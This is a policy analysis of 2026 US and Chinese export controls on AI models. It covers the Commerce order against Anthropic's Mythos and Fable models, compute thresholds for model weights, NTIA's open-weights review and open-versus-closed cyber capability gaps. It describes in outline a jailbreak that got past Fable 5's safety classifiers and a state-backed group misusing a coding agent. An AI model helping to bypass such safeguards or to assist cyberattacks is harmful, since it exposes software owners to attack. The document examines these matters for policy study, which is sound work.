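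The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Both sides say that Amodei thought the bypass was minor. The 90 minutes could be the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter, and the hours of calls could be the argument before it. The accounts conflict directly on whether officials warned Anthropic before the order. Nolan's source said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat, while Sacks said that officials had told it about the jailbreak and asked for a fix. Both statements could be true if the officials described a product fault and did not mention foreign intelligence services, but no record of the calls is public.

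Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic specifically or an extreme form of national-security caution. Outsiders have little way to tell either, because there is no published standard to compare the order with.

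### What ended the order

Anthropic says it tried to reproduce the findings in Amazon's report with other models. It reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5 on the most serious result. If this is right, what Amazon extracted from Fable 5 gave a Chinese service nothing it could not get from a domestic model. But Anthropic ran the test in its own defence, and nobody else has published a repeat of it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, which shows what many in the field believed but doesn't independently confirm the result.

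The comparison also measures only what the researchers got out of the model, not what a more patient attacker would have gotten with the same method. Anthropic argues that the bypass gave access to routine defensive work, which its classifiers block only as a margin of safety, but not to any capabilities unique to Mythos. That claim matters more than the comparison and is harder for outsiders to check.

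The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards too. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the order, "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own verdict isn't public.

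In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He did not describe the evaluation. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement. In return, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so is not neutral, points out that the detailed commitments are secret and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement.

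The known changes between 12 and 30 June were therefore one new classifier and a set of promises, neither of which would do much against a foreign intelligence service that already had access. The withdrawal is easier to explain if officials were worried about the bypass than if they were worried about a known Chinese intrusion, although they may have dealt with an intrusion separately or given in to industry complaints.

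Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others helping to draft it. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion measures marginal risk. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on that criterion, so Anthropic has an interest in the scale's adoption, though the proposal is still more than the government has published.

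### How specific the evidence was

Lutnick named countries and a type of service as adversaries. He identified no unit, programme or operation, at least in the parts of the letter that reporters have quoted. The China-linked group that Albergotti described would be a more specific adversary, if it exists.

The evidence of capability is strong for Mythos 5, because Anthropic itself advertised what the model could do. For Fable 5, the question is how much of that capability a user could reach by getting past the safeguards, and the public evidence shows only modest results. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

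A foreign intelligence service could open an account under a false identity, get past the safeguards and look for flaws in American software. The case of GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025, shows that state-backed hackers will try something similar. But no official has said publicly that the bypass would have let such a group build a working attack that it could not have built with other models. No one has published an estimate of how likely such an attack would be or how much damage it would do.

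An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that any future model above it would have to go through the government before release. This reasoning fits a list-based control, but section 744.22 is an end-use rule, and in the letter the government said it was concerned about the intentions of foreign military intelligence. If the real test was capability, officials could have published the threshold, and other developers could have measured their models against it.

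### Lewis's objection and the case for the order

James Lewis argues in his essay for CEPA that the government acted on a hypothetical risk. He says officials can point to real examples of harm from missiles and from chemical and biological weapons, but not from AI. He adds that at least four other countries have hacking capabilities equal or close to those of the United States, and that China recently announced two or three programmes that find flaws about as well as Mythos does. If the government had secret intelligence, he says, it should have released some of it.

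Lewis is right that the public evidence was thin, but there is more of it than he suggests. GTG-1002 was a real case of state-backed hackers using an American model, even if most of its intrusions failed. A government's announcement about its own programmes is also weak evidence of what those programmes can do. Lewis cites estimates that Mythos does in hours what takes other tools weeks. Speed could matter even if other tools would eventually find the same flaws, because an attacker who finds them sooner has more time to use them before anyone repairs them.

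There is a good defence of the order even if Amazon's finding was not serious in itself. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable 5 was the best in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. The company had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, eventually. Within days of the launch, Amazon had reported its bypass, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had also made progress against the safeguards. An official could reasonably have taken the two reports as a sign that the safeguards might fail more widely, and stopped access while someone investigated. The relevant marginal risk would then be the gap between the full Mythos model and its rivals, which the eight-model comparison does not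 measure.

Some lawyers and critics accept parts of this. Mayer Brown doubts Commerce's authority but says the finding of an unacceptable risk had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) opposes export controls on models in general. But it says that a model of this class could give a hostile actor real advantages if its guardrails failed, and that using export controls against that danger "could be justifiable".

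This defence supports a pause on Fable 5 better than it supports the order Lutnick signed. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, so a weakness in Fable 5's classifiers was not a reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. A Chinese intrusion into Mythos would have been a reason, which may be why Albergotti's report seems plausible despite its single source. Even a pause on Fable 5 needs some explanation, because Anthropic hosted the model, kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and could have blocked suspicious accounts while it built the new classifier. How much an attacker could have gained in the meantime depends on how far the bypass reached, which the public evidence does not settle.

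### Reactions abroad

Foreign politicians treated the shutdown mainly as a warning about dependence on the United States. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call". Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. These politicians had no say in the decision, and neither France nor Britain was on the list of military-intelligence risks.

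Competitors promoted alternatives soon after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day for anyone to download and run, and advertised it as free from borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory promoted a model as free of export-control risk. They say that none of this was coincidence. The timing and the advertising may well have been responses to the order, but developers can't build a model in a day, so the models were presumably well under way before it. The launches also don't show how many customers left American suppliers.

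The order gave foreign buyers a reason to keep an alternative ready, even if they preferred Anthropic's models. An American company can no longer promise that access will continue as long as the customer pays and obeys the terms. This has been true since 12 June, and lifting the order did not change it, because Lutnick kept the power to issue another.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for the evidence, in the U.S. House's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu put twelve questions and wanted a reply by 26 June. Their questions cover most of what an outsider would need to know:

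- What facts supported the finding of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use?
- Which tests and reports lay behind it, and who carried them out?
- Did other models, including freely downloadable ones, have the same capability, and had Commerce tested them against the same standard?
- Had officials given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first?
- What would Commerce require before it lifted the control, and who would decide?

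They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and notice process that section 4817 requires. Their letter cites the wrong paragraph, which covers destinations and end uses, but the requirement appears elsewhere in the section.

No written reply appears to be public, and the closest thing to one is Kessler's testimony of 14 July. Besides discussing CAISI and interagency review, he told members that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He did not give the facts behind the finding, other models' scores or criteria for a future order. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government and expected public rules to follow. Those standards may follow, but his account implies that Commerce imposed the restrictions before it had them.

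Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary review in the President's executive order of 2 June. The order against Anthropic therefore warns other developers, whatever the evidence behind it. OpenAI had already limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

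In a letter of 3 August, five senators still described the original concern as "undisclosed" (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how the administration would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fault that a company can repair, and a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. They invited a classified annex if necessary, and the House members had offered a classified meeting. Some members of Congress may therefore have seen evidence that the public has not. As far as the public record shows, the government has released no intelligence about a Chinese or Russian plan to use the models, and it has not confirmed the suspected access by a China-linked group.

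## Controls on model weights set by training compute in the United States and China

The order against Anthropic followed a reported fault in a product already on sale. Seventeen months earlier, BIS had tried to control AI models that did not yet exist. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, which covered advanced chips as well as models. The entry for models, classification 4E091, required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

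According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Nobody could have misused or tested a covered model by then, so the case for the control was a forecast of what more compute would make possible.

### How the entry decided a case

A private model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is over the threshold, and any later training, such as fine-tuning for a narrower task, adds to the total. If the developer publishes the weights, the entry stops applying, because BIS exempted all published weights.

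A company could also train someone else's published model further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For a published model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be about 4 × 10²⁵.

The last exemption was for private models weaker than the best published one. BIS (2025) exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the most advanced published model. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, identified the best published model, and the number of operations needed to match it became a second threshold. If that number rose to 5 × 10²⁶, the developer's private model would no longer need a licence, without BIS amending the rule. Mondaq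 describes the exemption more simply, as a comparison of operations.

This was a rough test of marginal risk but, read literally, it could fail when an open model was trained efficiently. Suppose the world's best open model took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The number of operations needed to match it would then be below 10²⁶, so the exemption would free no models from control. An older private model trained inefficiently with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would still need a licence, even if the open model beat it on every test.

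Exporting weights that no exemption covered required a licence for every country, but BIS treated recipients differently depending on where they, or their ultimate parent companies, had their headquarters. Companies headquartered in 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Taiwan, could receive weights without applying for a licence. They could also store them in other countries, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if the storage met certain security standards. BIS would refuse applications by default for companies headquartered anywhere else.

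A Brazilian bank and a Chinese military laboratory therefore faced the same presumption. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) notes that the unlisted countries included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO. In the law firm's reading, Washington thought none of their governments had yet adopted similar controls on AI chips.

BIS was less strict about employees, waiving the deemed-export requirement for permanent, regular staff of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed country. An engineer from an unlisted country could therefore work with the weights in a California laboratory. The June 2026 order, by contrast, at first shut out Anthropic's foreign staff. BIS accepted some risk from insiders by granting the waiver, but without it the leading laboratories would have needed licences for many of their researchers.

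BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the data centre that trained the model contained chips subject to American export controls. Gibson Dunn thought this would cover nearly all advanced private models worldwide. It doubted that foreign developers would necessarily know about the claim or accept it.

### The dangers BIS named

BIS began the rule by describing the risks of advanced models, citing the February 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. According to BIS, the office judged that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also cited an April 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security on chemical, biological, radiological and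 nuclear threats. BIS's own example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives non-experts instructions and helps them troubleshoot.

These are capabilities and outlines of how they could be used to cause harm. BIS refers to the people who would use them this way as "malicious actors", both state and non-state, but does not name any service or programme that planned to use a model, or estimate how likely any of the harms are. The two assessments deserve some weight because the agencies behind them have access to secret intelligence, but neither can have drawn on experience with a model above the threshold if BIS was right that none existed.

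There was better evidence about how a hostile country might get around a control. Gibson Dunn reports that, according to BIS, Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS thought the danger was greater for weights, because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly. That inference is sensible, and it explains why BIS treated Brazil like China. But the evidence of evasion was about chips and doesn't show how often anyone had tried to obtain weights this way.

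BIS nevertheless turned the inference into guidance for exporters. It told cloud companies that helping to train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries created "a substantial risk" of an unlicensed export. The location of the headquarters was enough to trigger the warning.

### Why compute, and what it misses

BIS chose compute because it considered compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model" (quoted by Gibson Dunn). Using compute to indicate danger also assumes that performance predicts danger, which is much less well supported than the link between compute and performance.

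*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out the case for basing thresholds on training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to come with better capabilities, and more capable models may do more damage if somebody misuses them. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a limit on it is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model.

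A compute threshold also lets developers find out early whether they will need a licence, because they can estimate a model's compute before training begins, whereas they can test its capabilities only after at least some training.

The second step is weaker. A chemistry or biology model of the kind BIS described may need far less compute than a general-purpose system, because its task is much narrower. The entry could therefore have missed the example BIS used to justify it. It would also have covered a large model with no unusual ability in weapons or hacking.

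Copying by distillation creates a different gap. Suppose the copy takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the original took 3 × 10²⁶. The copy crosses the threshold only if the original's training counts too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the training of these "teacher" models, as did European Commission draft guidelines. This would work when one company owns both models. A company that copies a rival's model through fraudulent accounts probably doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and has a strong incentive not to report it.

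A model's design also affects how much compute its training takes. Many recent systems are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their network for each piece of text. By the usual naming convention, the large Chinese model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters (individual weights), of which 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). By that rule, the model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active. A mixture of experts is not as strong as a model of the same size that uses all its parameters at once, but the count of operations tends to understate its strength.

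### How efficiency moves the line

Better training methods also raise the level of performance that can be reached below a fixed compute threshold. RAND reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend had continued, the performance that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would later have taken fewer operations, as follows.

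| Date | Operations needed for the same performance |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ |
| September 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| May 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2027 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, a developer could then reach the original level of danger with an eighth of the compute and without a licence. These figures are rough, because the rate may have changed since 2023 and may differ between abilities. If the halving time were 16 months instead, the figure for January 2027 would still have fallen, but only to about 3.5 × 10²⁵.

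Meanwhile, developers were using more compute each year, so more models would have crossed the threshold. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it over time. Whether that would have made sense depends on the control's purpose. If BIS wanted to keep a particular ability away from hostile users, such as help with a biological weapon, efficiency gains were a reason to lower the threshold. If it wanted to keep American models ahead of foreign ones, it could raise the threshold as the leading models grew. BIS cited both aims, the second by quoting Congress's statement that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. The exemption for models weaker than the best published one fits the second aim better, because it leaves an ability uncontrolled once anyone can download a model that has it, even if the ability is still dangerous.

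### Objections and replies

The main technical objection was raised before the rule, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed an earlier BIS plan to make developers report on large models. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) said that compute thresholds could overlook strong models that use less compute, and that some high-compute models might pose little threat. ITIF wanted BIS to use performance instead. In a related comment on the 10²⁶ threshold, Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the assumption that making models larger automatically leads to something dangerous.

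Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the other measures also have problems. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmarks, revenue, number of users, uses and number of parameters as alternatives. Revenue and number of users are known only after release, which is too late if the aim is to stop copies of the weights from leaving the country. Benchmark scores are available sooner, but officials must first agree on which tests matter, and a developer that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to make its model score badly.

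The reply is convincing if crossing the threshold only leads to closer examination. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as a trigger that can pick out a subset of models for regulation, and the developer of a model wrongly picked out for testing loses some time and money. Under 4E091, crossing the threshold led straight to a licence requirement and, for most countries, a presumption of refusal. BIS gave developers no way to avoid this by showing that their models lacked the dangerous abilities. The only capability-based exemption required showing that a published model was at least as good. Requiring tests of models above 10²⁶ operations before deciding on licences would have kept most of the proxy's advantages and answered much of ITIF's objection.

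### Why BIS dropped the control on weights

The licence requirement never took practical effect. BIS had given exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, under President Trump, it told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and said it would formally rescind and replace it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The entry for weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed it.

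The known reasons are about costs and diplomacy. Morrison Foerster says that BIS abandoned enforcement amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the diffusion rule's impact. The protests were about the whole rule, which mostly covered chips. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it discussed remote access to chips and servers but not weights. Neither Morrison Foerster's account nor the BIS announcement mentions new evidence that stolen weights would be less dangerous than BIS had thought, or that fewer adversaries wanted them.

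BIS kept some of its January 2025 changes, namely a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. It therefore seems to have considered the parts separately, yet it gave no reason for dropping the control on model weights. Officials may have decided that published models had made the control pointless, or that companies would protect such valuable files without being told to. Either reason would be respectable, but would need its own evidence.

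Models have since become much better at cyberattacks, which supports part of BIS's forecast. But 4E091 would not have stopped the GTG-1002 hackers or the Chinese developers who copied Claude, whatever compute threshold BIS had chosen, because both groups used Anthropic's hosted service and didn't need the weights. For the same reason, it would have done little against the bypass of Fable 5.

### China's draft of October 2026

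On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft with the same number in it. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which quotes the Chinese wording, explains that exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

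- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a "global leading" level of capability, which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture and training methods. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also describes training on "important data" as part of the test, which seems to combine two entries. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a separate, stricter entry, under which China would prohibit the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data.

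The compute threshold would not have covered any Chinese model when the draft appeared. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. At RAND's rate of efficiency gains, a run of that size in October 2026 would match the performance of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations in January 2025. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 16 months instead, it would match only about half that many. Chinese models may therefore already have reached the level at which BIS first wanted to require a licence, even though their training compute is well below the threshold. The Chinese commerce ministry said publicly that it had consulted international practice in drafting the additions, so it may have adopted the threshold mainly because others use it.

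The other two tests matter more. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Total size is a better measure of mixture-of-experts models than compute is, although a developer could design a model to stay just under the threshold. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, so the size test would cover more of the industry over time.

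The ranking test is vague. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, among other things, and the ministries do not say whose rankings count. A model could need a licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world. A high safety ranking makes little sense as a measure of danger, but the test is a fair guide to which models China most wants to keep.

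A spokesperson for the ministry cited the risk that non-state actors or "malicious entities" could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and said that AI should remain under human control. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. The published reasons are therefore no more specific than BIS was about who the adversary is. They describe targets in slightly more detail, but the reports of them contain no incident, test result or estimate of likelihood.

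Other accounts suggest a commercial motive. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and Chinese analysts told Global Times that the changes would prevent an outflow of core technology. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, sees them as a response to Western countries' demands for control over key technologies. The tests also support the commercial reading, since worldwide use and training efficiency are better measures of a model's value than of the harm it could do. But Chinese leaders may not separate commercial aims from national security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

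The ministries allowed a month for comments, but a registration requirement applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports already under way, and identify the recipient, the user and the intended use. ChinaTalk could find no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. Companies won't disclose hostile plans on the forms, but the forms could show who is acquiring Chinese models and for what declared purpose. BIS never obtained comparable information under 4E091 because it never enforced the entry.

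Both governments treated published models more leniently. The Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the authorities promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the effect of the control will depend heavily on how freely officials grant those licences. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

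## The 2024 US decision not to restrict open model weights

BIS exempted published weights from its January 2025 rule, and China's ministries largely left them alone in their draft. Less than six months before the BIS rule, another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), made the fullest official case for not restricting them. President Biden had asked for its advice in an October 2023 executive order, and NTIA considered 332 public comments before it replied in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to justify restrictions and too little to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government to watch for specific dangers and keep the ability to step in, while letting developers continue to publish weights.

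### Why NTIA chose to wait

NTIA studied models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons or by finding and exploiting software flaws. It counted the risk from publishing a model's weights only if the risk met three conditions:

- it is greater than if the developer had kept the weights private;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller models;
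- it goes beyond the risk from open models that are already out.

Very little evidence in 2024 could meet all three. NTIA found that no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that the added risk of cyberattack was unclear. It also expected restrictions to hinder research, including safety research, and thought they might push investment and talent abroad. The danger would remain if other countries that could build such models did not restrict them too.

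NTIA also argued that a ban would stop researchers from learning about the risks. This is true of models too weak to do much damage, but with the first really dangerous model, people would be learning from damage that nobody could undo. NTIA recognized that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence that justified a restriction might arrive too late for the restriction to work. It proposed testing the leading closed models as an early warning, because open models usually caught up with them within months or years. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway".

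### What NTIA would have counted as enough

As a general rule, NTIA said the government should consider stepping in when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. That is vague, so NTIA added an example of how to apply it to one danger, a model that helps someone inside the United States make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person would need to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. The table shows where NTIA's sample responses included restricting access to models. The other sample responses were to restrict the materials or to control how customers retrain closed models.

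| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Yes, the only response | Yes, the only response | No | No |

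NTIA offered the grid as an illustration of the method and left the real thresholds to specialists, but the grid still indicates what kind of evidence NTIA had in mind. Officials would need a demonstrated capability and part of a traced route to harm, but no named adversary or numerical estimate. A convincing test in which hobbyists made the weapon would have been enough for officials to consider restriction, wherever the materials came from. NTIA argued for waiting, but it did not require intelligence about a hostile programme.

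### The marginal-risk framework

NTIA took one of its definitions of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out six steps for judging whether an open model makes a particular misuse worse. One of its two worked examples is the automatic discovery of software flaws, which is close to the problem of the official with the flaw-finding model.

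1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. In the example, anyone from a lone hacker to a state might use a model to search for flaws.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used free automated tools to find flaws, and they need only one that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.
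4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used one to automate the search. They also doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular tool that hunts for flaws, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
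6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better tools than attackers and actually use them, and that improving models do not dramatically change the balance between the two.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion holds only as long as the assumptions in the sixth step do. Some closed models of 2026 can build working attacks largely by themselves, so a finding from February 2024 is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody published one of them.

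The same six steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had already caused clear harm, some ran on a phone, and plausible defences seemed hard to find. But many image models fell below the minimum size in NTIA's definition, so it left out some of the models behind the best-documented harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't by itself show an increase in risk. It also doesn't show that the risk is small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. The framework also doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

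### When small increases add up

NTIA's third condition compares each new open model with those already released, so the comparison starts afresh with every release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, in which many slight increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous model.

In the invented example used earlier for marginal risk, each percentage point added to the attackers' success rate costs $20 million a year. Suppose each new open model adds two points, or $40 million, and the government restricts any model that adds more than $100 million. After five releases, the annual loss has grown by $200 million, though no model has come near the limit. If officials had compared each model with the situation before the first release, the third would have crossed the limit, at $120 million.

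*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging an open model only by how its answers compare with those of other models, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. An open model and a closed model with the same test scores may therefore pose different risks.

Despite the objection about small steps, comparing a model with what is available now is the right way to decide whether a particular control is worthwhile. If the official notices the problem at the fifth release, restricting that model would save $40 million a year, not $200 million, because the first four models are already on people's computers. Officials also need a comparison with a fixed baseline to judge whether the policy of approving each release has worked and how much the country should now spend on defence. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines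 in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

Defences can also improve between releases, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, so the total need not rise with every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real drawback, but letting developers match their competitors' weaker safeguards is also how standards slip. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests that a single company could start a sudden decline if many others lowered their safeguards in response.

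NTIA partly anticipated the problem of small steps. It wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another, and its sample grid tracks who can make a weapon at all, a measure that doesn't reset with each release. The monitoring plan would therefore protect against small steps, but only if someone carried it out.

### How much of the monitoring was built

In 2024 NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The government has since set up much of the necessary testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones. According to the National Law Review, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May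 2026. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. These evaluations measure the policymaking runway, much as NTIA had proposed.

It is much less clear whether any agency set the thresholds or decided in advance what it would do when a model crossed one. The Commerce Department cited no thresholds in the published parts of its June 2026 order against Anthropic. A month later, Kessler still described objective standards as yet to come. Without thresholds, officials can see from test results that a model has improved, but they still have to argue about whether it has improved enough to matter.

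### How far open models trail

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of general ability. The average gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The most detailed comparison of open and closed models on cyberattack is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July 2026. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to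 ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a cheap model is not much use to an attacker if it gets stuck, and DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was behind the frontier even then.

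Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models trailed by six to seven months on its cyber index. This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's four months, the true figure would be closer to eight. However, the private testers often ran open models through outside hosting companies, which may have made the models perform worse.

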